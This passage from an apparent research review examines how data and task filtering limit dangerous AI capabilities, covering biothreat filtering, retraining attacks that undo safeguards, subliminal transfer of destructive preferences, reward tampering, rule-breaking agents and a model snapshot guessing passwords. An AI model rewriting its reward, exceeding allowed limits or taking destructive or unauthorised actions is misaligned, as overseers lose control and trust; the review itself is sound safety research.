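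This is encouraging for developers because larger models did not generalize well enough to make exclusion pointless. However, the filtered models also improved with size, though more slowly. If a certain score on viral proteins were dangerous, a large enough filtered model might still reach it.

### Most of the loss was in retroviruses

Filtering affected some viruses more than others. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, made up about 18% of the viral proteins in the hidden-residue test. At the largest size, they accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss among families with at least 20 test sequences.

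The six retrovirus assays also accounted for just over half of the largest model's total drop in rank correlation across the 31 viral assays in the mutation test. Its correlation fell by an average of 0.342 on those six. The drop was 0.294 for the family that includes dengue, but with only three assays this could be chance. For the influenza family it was only 0.018.

The loss on influenza may be small because the unfiltered model never learned much about influenza, so it does not show that the filtered model learned about influenza from other proteins. The unfiltered model did best on retroviruses by a wide margin, giving the correct hidden residue a typical probability of 35%, compared with 19% for the next-best family. Filtering tended to reduce performance more on families where the unfiltered model had been better. ESM-2 models are also relatively weak on viral proteins, so a model that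 had learned influenza proteins well might lose much more from the same filter.

### Folding and infecting

At the two largest model sizes, filtering reduced scores more on assays of viral fitness than on assays of stability. Stability is how well a protein keeps its folded shape. Fitness assays measure how well the protein does its job, such as helping a virus enter a cell or copy itself. Maiwald and colleagues think the difference may arise because training on non-viral proteins transfers better to some kinds of prediction than to others.

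That is what we would expect if physical rules transfer and virus-specific regularities do not. A viral protein folds under the same physical forces as a yeast protein. A mutation that puts a water-attracting residue in the tightly packed core will probably destabilize either one, and a model can learn this from yeast alone. But yeast proteins contain little information about how a particular virus attaches to human cells or which changes hide it from antibodies. Predicting viral fitness requires component skills in both folding and infection, and a model can learn only the folding skills from the permitted data.

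The evidence for this explanation is fairly thin. The main benchmark had 21 viral fitness assays but only six viral stability assays, and the two sets covered different proteins. If most of the retrovirus assays measured fitness, the same few experiments could have produced both patterns. The contact test results also don't fit the explanation well, because contacts depend on folding, yet filtering made the models worse at predicting them in viral proteins. Perhaps the models predict contacts partly by recognizing families of related proteins, rather than by applying general rules about folding.

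A comparison between virus families better supports the idea that much viral knowledge is specific. At 650 million parameters, removing only some families hurt performance mainly on those families and had little effect on the rest, so even other viruses were apparently poor substitutes for the missing data. The narrowest filter therefore did nearly two-thirds as much damage on viral proteins as the broadest, although it removed only about one sequence in 900, compared with about one in 21.

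This matters for the five levels of control over biological data that Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Most data would remain unrestricted, while the strictest controls would cover measurements of what makes potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. They assume that a model's abilities closely follow the information in its training data, and they acknowledge that the scheme would need revision if models could generalize well enough from limited kinds of data. The results for separate virus families favour this assumption, but the 36% shows that it holds only in part.

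### Practice on permitted proteins

Transfer can also continue after the original training. Maiwald and colleagues took the largest model trained under the broadest filter and trained it further to rank mutations, using laboratory results from 122 non-viral assays. They then tested it on 18 viral assays that were not in its training data.

After practice on harmless exercises, the filtered model's rank correlation on viral assays rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model scored about 0.257 before any such practice, so the exercises closed 63% of the gap. On another 16 viral assays from a separate benchmark, they closed 33%. The filtered model probably already had some relevant knowledge and learned to use it better.

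The unfiltered model also improved with the same practice and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the exclusion kept most of its effect as measured by *a* − *b*. But someone who wants to misuse the filtered model cares about *b*, which rose by half even though the practice included no viral proteins. A developer who tested the model before this practice and relied on that result afterwards would have underestimated *b*.

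Excluding viral proteins from training offers less protection once a model's parameters are public. Maiwald and colleagues found that later training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance with few resources. Exclusion also limits only the models whose developers use it, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts the Evo series among only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguards. General-purpose models are now an alternative to these tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the GPT-6 models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, without a specialized biology model.

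## Language models trained without weapons-related text

A general-purpose language model learns about viruses mainly from documents, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to filter text. Filtering has had its clearest successes with these models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Each copy was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The copies therefore provide both *a* and *b*, as the protein models did.

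### A filter in two stages

The first stage of the filter used a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two. This step cleared about 92% of the documents and required very little computation.

In the second stage, a small language model classifies the remaining documents by their content, so a news report can stay in the training set even if it mentions pathogens. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version of the filter had no second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was about 8% of the main training text.

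To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about fairly harmless facts from the same fields. Models can do well on it with test-taking tricks. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They made two harder versions. One leaves out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options.

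| Test | No filter | Word list only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Biothreat questions, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

General knowledge hardly changed. When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, so *b* − *c* was roughly zero. Filtering was less effective when the models could see the options. The word list lowered the score by 7.6 points but left it 10.4 points above chance, which is 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

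Some of those 10.4 points probably have little to do with knowledge of biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about these threats, hoping to make them even less competent, but the models' scores often went up. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. The rest of the points could come from ordinary biology that the filter allowed, or from documents that it missed.

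### Retraining the model or supplying the facts

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and safeguards that developers add after the original training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on biothreat papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and found them more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with the best safeguards of this kind. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text undid one such safeguard, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions.

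The 300 million tokens used for retraining amount to less than 0.06% of each model's original training data, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding suitable text than computing power. The WMDP documents and questions, which also cover other subjects, cost over $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous documents could require more expertise.

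Putting the missing information in the prompt is much easier. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, made these answers worse. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack in which the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the abstract.

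O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a passage with a search engine, so can the person using the model, who then gains little from its help. This lessens the concern about people who can understand the passage, but a novice may need the model to explain it, and the filtered models could still do that.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence in it is a problem. Single sentences can matter, since OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology,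 a closely related field.

The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. In one version, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but does not learn to predict them. The more thorough version also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder.

Removing tokens reduced skill in biology less than removing documents did, for the same loss of medical skill. The largest model trained with placeholders scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal on biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

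The effect grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the model trained with placeholders, and about one thirtieth to match the model trained with document filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of what a small model learns from a medical paper is ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which it can learn as well from other text. A large model has already learned these, so more of its improvement comes from the medical content.

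It is unclear whether this trend will continue. Larger models also learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable one might acquire a dangerous ability from the few passages that a filter misses. They also found that adding even a few errors to the classifier's labels made filtering much less effective. Casper and colleagues identify gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI released, as the case in which filtering was ineffective. They find such results hard to compare because developers often do not publish how much text they removed.

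### Training against a subject

Filtering leaves a model's behaviour on the missing subject to chance. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the discarded documents to push the model away from the subject. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make the text it has just read easier to predict. After every 50 such steps, the method takes one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which makes medical text harder to predict.

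The table compares three methods on models with about a billion parameters. The first two columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers to exam questions. The last column shows how much medical research text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Increase in error, medicine | Increase in error, biology | Tokens needed to catch up |
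|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Both kinds of filtering did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, and suppression did about a seventh as much. The suppressed model also needed 20 times as much text to catch up as the model with document filtering alone. But that was still only two million tokens, the length of a few hundred research papers, so the protection is weak, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge.

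These figures look far worse for filtering than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because the two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi's models had trained on educational web pages, so even the unfiltered one had probably seen few research papers. A filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, which depend more on facts. On medical exam questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still scored lower than the document-filtered one after longer retraining, though suppression no longer had an advantage over token filtering.

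### Putting a subject where it can be deleted

Another approach lets the model learn the subject, but in a part of the network that the developer can later remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small share of a model's parameters for biology and trained the model on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. The researchers switched those parameters off for some of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining, unlabelled articles could change any parameter. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

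This method works surprisingly well on unlabelled text. Once the labelled articles have made the reserved parameters good at biology, the model uses them whenever it processes biology text. An unlabelled biology article therefore changes mostly those parameters too, so deleting them removes most of what the model learned from that article.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge remains after deletion in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. When a document filter misses the same text, the model learns from all of it. The share that remained after deletion was smaller in larger models, although the largest tested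 had only 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues built a version with a large core and four small removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology module for vetted vaccine researchers and leave it off for everyone else. With accurate labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and one training run produced a set of models that would have taken five runs with filtering.

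The researchers then removed half of the labels. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as harmless, and the filtered model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training. The model with the modules removed did as well as an unfiltered model after 60% of its training. This is a clear improvement, but models learn fastest early in training, so the model still knew a lot about those subjects.

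### Facts that a model has to read

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering limits knowledge better than it limits dispositions. They describe knowledge as precise and drawn from a small number of documents, while a model can show a disposition, such as using toxic language, without knowing anything in particular. The contrast between knowledge and skill is more useful for a task filter.

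Suppose a laboratory labels a sample with a random four-digit number. A model that has never seen the label has one chance in 10,000 of guessing it, however large the model is and whatever else it has read. If a fact is statistically independent of all the remaining training data, no learner can use that data to improve its guess, so *b* equals *c*. Sorting names into alphabetical order, however, takes the same procedure for every list, so a model that has practised on other lists can sort a particular list just as well when that list is removed from its training.

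Most real facts are less arbitrary than the label. A chemist can estimate a substance's boiling point from those of similar substances, and a model may similarly be able to use the facts a filter kept to infer one it removed. A filter should therefore work best on facts with few connections to the rest of the training data. This could also explain why removing an entire field of science works better than removing a niche topic, according to Casper and colleagues. The rest of virology contains clues about a removed virology topic, and few of those clues remain if the filter removes the whole field.

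Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string functions involved both arbitrary facts, such as what the name func_16 meant, and the skill of combining functions, which carried over to new ones.

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence for the distinction in a realistic subject. The filtered models answered questions well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to reason from them. Rathi and Radford's results on medical exams fit this explanation too. One exam involves diagnosing patients from descriptions or deciding what to do for them, which requires reasoning as well as knowledge. Their filtered models scored near chance on it while performing normally in other sciences, presumably because they lacked the medical knowledge to reason from.

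None of these studies tested whether filtering can remove a skill when the model still has the facts it depends on. Roland and colleagues came closest with cybersecurity and Lisp. A model trained on other programming languages should be able to work out much of Lisp, so removing Lisp should have had less effect than removing virology. But their main results are averages over all the removed subjects, which hides any such difference. Their cybersecurity material also consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the models predicted that text, not whether the models could find a flaw in a program.

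A better experiment would be to train two otherwise identical models, one without any text on computer security, and give both two tests. The first would cover well-known flaws in old software. In the second, the models would look for flaws in new programs. If filtering removes knowledge of specific flaws more than the general skill of finding them, the filtered model should do far worse than the other on the first test but only somewhat worse on the second.

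### Hazards that need both

Most serious hazards require both facts and skills, and a shortage of either can prevent harm. Suppose a procedure depends on five obscure facts, and a model without them has a 10% chance of guessing each one. Even if its planning is perfect, it will get all five right only about once in 100,000 attempts.

In biology, it may also take weeks of laboratory work to discover that a guess was wrong, and the experimenter may not be able to tell which of the five facts was the problem. Missing facts therefore seem to be a serious obstacle to making biological weapons, although a weapon also requires practical laboratory skill. WMDP-Bio covers only a small part of this knowledge and skill. O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may also depend on abilities such as interpreting images and using tools.

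Breaking into computers depends less on remembered facts. An attacker who has a program's source code can put it in the prompt, where it supplies most of the relevant facts, much as the abstracts did in *Deep Ignorance*. The model can also run the program and get immediate feedback on whether an attack worked. The rest is mostly skill at reading code and planning, which training on ordinary programming also teaches.

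This may explain why filtering has worked fairly well for biological threats while Claude Opus 5 became good at hacking without training on cybersecurity tasks. The comparison is not fair, though, because O'Brien and colleagues removed text from a small model's training data and tested its knowledge, while Anthropic left tasks, but probably not text, out of a very large model's training and tested its skills.

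A model that can search the internet can look up published facts that were left out of its training data, so skill, rather than knowledge, becomes the main limit for many more hazards. Removing a fact from the training data helps most when the fact is hard to find by searching.

### Filtering tasks instead of texts

A task filter usually withholds practice, which mainly builds skill rather than teaching facts. This is clearest when a program grades each attempt as a success or a failure, because such a grade carries at most one bit of information. A learner guessing a four-digit label would need about 5,000 attempts on average, even if it never repeated a guess, while a document could give the number in one sentence.

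A task filter is therefore at a disadvantage compared with the text filter in *Deep Ignorance*, whose success is not a reason to expect the same from filtering tasks. A task filter doesn't remove facts that the language model learned from text before it began training on tasks, and other tasks can often provide the practice that the filter blocks.

Some tasks contain facts. A reading exercise may include a passage about a dangerous subject, and a task filter can block it for the same reason a text filter would. Learners can also discover facts by experiment. The hide-and-seek agents found that they could ride on top of a box, a fact about their simulator that nobody had written down for them. That fact was useless elsewhere, but a learner that made enough attempts in a simulator built from real measurements of dangerous viruses could discover true and hazardous facts. A task filter that excluded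 such simulators would withhold information that the learner might have no other way to get.

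## Facts and habits learned from examples that each look harmless

Removing a fact from the training data does little good if the remaining data imply it. Examples that each look harmless can also change what a model tends to do without teaching it a new skill. A filter that inspects one example at a time can miss both problems, even if the model never combines two skills.

### A city inferred from distances

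Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could recover a fact that no training document stated. They gave code names, such as City 50337, to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short questions and answers about the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and they added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances.

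One such example reveals very little. If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. Unlike the random label in the previous section, the city's location can therefore be worked out from the documents together. But no single document contains it, so a filter that checks documents separately has no reason to remove any of them.

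When asked which city a code name stood for, the trained models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about the city. When asked to pick a common food of the city from five options, with the four wrong ones from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random guess. They answered without writing out any reasoning, so a developer monitoring their output would not have seen how they reached their answers.

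The method often failed with less famous places. If the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 saw the results of individual coin flips and could not tell biased coins from fair ones, though GPT-4 could. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to piece together hidden facts in situations that mattered for safety.

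An obscure detail of a weapon is probably closer to Ankara than to Paris in how familiar it is to the models. They already knew where Paris was and what people ate there, so training only had to attach a new name to it. But familiarity cannot explain every result, because after training on single input-output pairs, the models could also write definitions of simple functions, including x + 883, which they are unlikely to have seen often.

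Later research suggests a simple mechanism for some of these results. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found that training on several tasks of this kind had much the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, according to Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues in *Beyond Owls* (2026). Such an effect would fit the preference for Istanbul, since a fixed push can move a model towards an idea it already has but may not convey much new detail. The clues also need not arrive together, since *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to draw inferences about later examples.

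### An unsafe preference in filtered records

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The same paper describes a teacher that was told to love dolphins and paraphrased sentences that were negative about them. Automated checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, yet the student trained on them came to favour dolphins.

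Dang, Xie and Younis (April 2026) tested a more dangerous preference in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing a report. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean". The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trained only on the remaining plans.

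The researchers tested students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had violated the terms of service. An agent could delete the account or take a reversible step, such as suspending it. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

A second filter, based on meaning, did not help. Another language model read each plan and flagged any hint of destruction, however it was worded. It caught all five destructive plans that the researchers had planted as a check and passed all three harmless ones. It then removed one of 1,200 records, a call to a tool for purging data that the word filter had missed. Only 436 records had survived the word filter, so the 1,200 presumably includes those already discarded. Students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action in 41.8% of trials.

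Results varied widely between training runs, so the increase from 35.5% to 41.8% does not mean that the second filter made matters worse. With the word filter alone, three runs of the same procedure gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Removing the single flagged record raised the 8.8% result to 27.8%.

Dang and colleagues also trained two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the deletion teacher's 150 tasks, but with a reversible action replacing every destructive one. In a second test, agents could investigate for several steps before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated system.

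| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several steps | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Some of the effect in the first test came from the style of the plans. All the teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and students that copied this habit sometimes chose a destructive one immediately. When the agents could investigate before acting, the controls behaved much like the original model, but the deletion teacher's students still chose destructive actions 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action teacher's students.

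Several other tests found little or no effect. When the researchers trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students did not pick up the habit, perhaps because the teacher had learned it less strongly. In a more realistic test of shell commands, students set file permissions too loosely in only 2 of 26 tasks, which could be chance. When a task explicitly prohibited destruction, students almost always obeyed. Their scores on general tests were close to the original model's. The training changed what the students did by default in unclear situations but left their skills much as they were.

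Nobody knows how the preference survived the filters. The surviving plans used milder actions than the reversible-action teacher's, so copying them should have made the students more cautious. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter itself may have created the signal. It discarded 39% to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but less than 1% of the control teachers', so the surviving tasks were a skewed sample. Inspecting each surviving plan would not reveal this, because the information would be in which plans were missing. But this is not the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter discarded much less and the preference still reached the students.

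Blocking a suspected route can also shift students away from their teacher's preference. *A balloon effect* (2026) describes an attempt to hold fixed the number values that carried a preference. Students of a teacher that preferred ravens to snails then shifted towards snails.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that this kind of transfer depends on LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments with animal preferences, transfer disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead. Transfer also depended on context. A student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training, but in about 13% without it, close to the 9% before training.

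Dang and colleagues used LoRA for all their training, so their result may not apply to a developer who trains every parameter. LoRA is common enough, though, that the risk would matter even if it were limited to that method. Their result also conflicts with that of Nief and colleagues, who found no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, the model in which Dang and colleagues saw the largest increase in destructive choices.

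Hidden transfer can also involve skills. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in short texts, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The researchers also tested a disposition by training students only on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a type of conditional habit that Dang and colleagues could not, training students to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name.

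These experiments used settings that made transfer easier. In the chess experiment, students trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers the teacher wrote. Dubiński and colleagues do not claim that the effect is common in practice.

### When a model writes the curriculum

A language model that writes tasks, like Gemini in SIMA 2, may also write example solutions or grade attempts. If such a model has an unsafe preference, the learner might acquire it even if a task filter correctly passes every task. A developer would therefore have to test how the task-writing model behaves as well as inspect what it writes.

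The risk probably depends on what the learner trains on. The student models in Dang and colleagues' experiments learned to reproduce the teacher's text, so the closest parallel is a curriculum with worked solutions. A learner that trains by trial and error reads the task but reinforces its own attempts, so it may pick up much less from the task's wording, though none of these experiments tested that case.

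A teacher model can pass on a disposition just by scoring a student model's answers, if the scores are detailed enough. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful responses on narrow subjects, such as medical advice. Students then answered harmless questions, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token in their answers. Students based on Llama 3.1 later gave harmful responses in 67% of tests, compared with 7% for the original model. In a similar experiment with another model, filtering out harmful answers before the students trained on them made no difference.

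Changing the questions to mathematics problems reduced the rate to about 25%. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which bad habits a student acquires, while the training data determine how strong those habits are. An ordinary grader returns one score for a whole attempt, which contains far less information than a probability for every token, so a student should acquire less from a grader.

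Using a generator from a different model family may also help. Dubiński and colleagues found that skill at counting letters did not pass from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the preference for deletion did pass from Llama to Qwen, but the average increase was only 9 percentage points, and one of the three students was less destructive than the original Qwen model.

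### Rule-breaking on new kinds of task

The scoring of a harmless-looking task can also encourage a bad disposition. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a curriculum that began with mild ways of gaming a score and progressed to more serious ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recounts that some models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. They did this in less than 1% of held-out attempts, but neither retraining them not to game scores nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

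Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied tasks with legitimate goals and clearly stated rules. In one kind, an agent completes computing jobs and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. Nothing stops it from exceeding the limit, and the extra requests let it finish more jobs. Shen checked that an agent could complete every task within the rules, and that breaking them in some way would score higher than any approach that followed them.

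A filter that read the instructions would probably approve such a task, since they call for useful work within a limit. But the score measures only the work, whether or not the agent respects the limit. To detect this, the filter would have to compare the best score an agent could earn within the limit with the best it could earn by breaking it.

Shen trained a model with four billion parameters in two ways. One version earned only the task's score. The other lost 1 point if it broke any rule during an attempt. For an ideal learner, such a penalty makes obedience the best policy if

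penalty > best score with a violation − best lawful score.

In one task, the best score within the rules was 0.87 and a known violation scored 0.91, so a penalty of more than 0.04 would have brought the violation below the best score within the rules.

After training on the score alone, the agent profited from a violation in 70.8% of its attempts at the tasks with limited requests, up from 12.5%. The training also made the agent more skilled, raising its average work score from 0.83 to almost 1 in attempts where it had permission to send more requests. A developer who looked only at completed work would have seen the improvement but missed the change in disposition.

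Reducing the share of training tasks that rewarded violations only delayed the habit. After equal amounts of training, a model whose tasks all rewarded violations committed profitable ones in 81.3% of attempts, compared with 18.8% for a model with a quarter of its tasks rewarding them. But with longer training, the second model reached 97.9%. A filter that removed most of these badly scored tasks could therefore still leave enough to teach the habit.

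Shen then tested the agents on kinds of task they had not been trained on. Agents trained on four other kinds of task completed more software repairs than the original model, so skill carried over. To test whether rule-breaking also carried over, Shen took agents trained on tasks that limited spending and requests and had them publish finished products with a valid test report and approval. Partway through, the owner changed the testing rule, which invalidated the existing report even though the product had not changed.

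| Training tasks | New tasks | Original model | Score only | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | Publishing under changing rules | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| Resource limits | Publishing under changing rules and permissions | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Software repair | Spending limits, first set | 60% | 75% | 56% |
| Software repair | Spending limits, second set | 63% | 74% | 63% |

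The figures are the share of attempts in which the agent broke a rule. All three versions completed all the required work in both publishing tests, so the differences in those tests reflect disposition rather than skill.

Training on the score alone increased rule-breaking in three of the four tests. The evidence is moderate. In the first test, attempts completed without a violation fell from 43 to 34 out of 64, which could be chance. Shen repeated that test with the same tasks described as warehouse, finance, manufacturing and public-service work, and the number fell in three of the four settings. On tasks about reporting the results of automated software checks, however, violations rose only from 0 to 2 in 24 attempts, and neither violation was profitable. Shen compared single trained models, so it is unclear whether repeated runs would vary as much as those of Dang and colleagues.

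### Caution carries over too

Shen's penalty had the opposite effect. In the first publishing test, the agent trained with the penalty completed 57 of 64 attempts without a violation, compared with 34 for the score-only agent. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The penalty-trained agent's training had included limits on spending and requests but no rules about reports or approvals. In one case, it renewed an outdated report and obtained a new approval before publishing, while the score-only agent published under the old approval.

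On new tasks that allowed more requests, the agent used the extra requests within the rules in 94 of 96 attempts, as often as the score-only agent did, so it had not simply become overcautious. But its caution carried over better to some tasks than to others. After training on software repair, the penalty mainly kept rule-breaking on spending tasks from rising above the original model's already high rate.

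Askin and colleagues found that good behaviour could spread more easily than bad. Harmful behaviour spread most strongly to tasks similar to those used in training, but training the same models on good responses to almost any one kind of task reduced harmful responses to near zero across a broad set of questions. The researchers suspect that this was easier because the models had already received extensive safety training. If so, a model without that training might not recover as readily.

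Caution can also spread to tasks where it is inappropriate. When Dang and colleagues used a teacher that preferred reversible actions, its students chose a reversible action in 82.7% of tasks that required deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Their filter had not removed examples of reversible actions, so the students may simply have imitated those examples.

The timing of safety training also seems to matter. When Shen trained an agent with the penalty from the start, it broke the request limit in 4 of 48 attempts. When Shen first trained an agent on the score alone and added the penalty later, it still broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for an agent that continued without a penalty.

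## Testing what the learner can do, and when to test it

A capability evaluation measures the trained learner directly, so evaluators don't have to work out what its training tasks taught it. In the notation of the first section, a task filter keeps H out of S, while an evaluation tests how much of a sample of H is in C. A skill counts the same whether the learner practised it, combined it from other skills or read about it. Such tests showed that Claude Opus 5 could attack small company networks, although Anthropic says it never deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks.

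### From a harm to a score

Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 5 could help with biological weapons are a good example. Anthropic begins by naming a harm in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks. The harm is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

Developers cannot test for this harm by letting it happen, so they build tasks that stand in for parts of it. Anthropic used two long planning exercises about obtaining and designing a virus, a set of virology questions with images, and an exercise in designing DNA that would get past manufacturers' safety screening.

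Testers then try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools and time and switching off its safeguards. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and a version without safeguards. For each test, it reported the highest score any of them achieved.

Finally, the developer compares the scores with thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 5 |
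|---|---|---|
| Two planning exercises | 0.80 on each | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 |
| Getting DNA past screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 |

Opus 5 passed the thresholds on everything except DNA screening. Anthropic still found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could give that much help, but it assumed the model could and applied the corresponding safeguards. The final decision is therefore a judgment based only partly on the scores, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot specify in advance exactly which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

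The judgment was harder for a more serious harm, help with developing new biological weapons. Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model, partly because of a 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are not much evidence, and a user who found a way to stop the checking might get much better results.

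### Hazards that nobody listed

An evaluation covers only the hazards that someone thought to test. OpenAI's researchers could not have written a test for riding on boxes in hide-and-seek, because they did not know that their simulator allowed it. Filters have the same problem. A developer may also use the same list of hazards for both, in which case anything missing from the list will get past both.

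Less structured testing can help. Sheth and colleagues suggest using language models to invent situations that might provoke unsafe behaviour, and using these to test the whole open-ended process instead of a fixed model. Monitoring ordinary use can also reveal unexpected behaviour. During Anthropic's internal trials of Opus 5, an intermediate snapshot accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

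### Tests that become too easy

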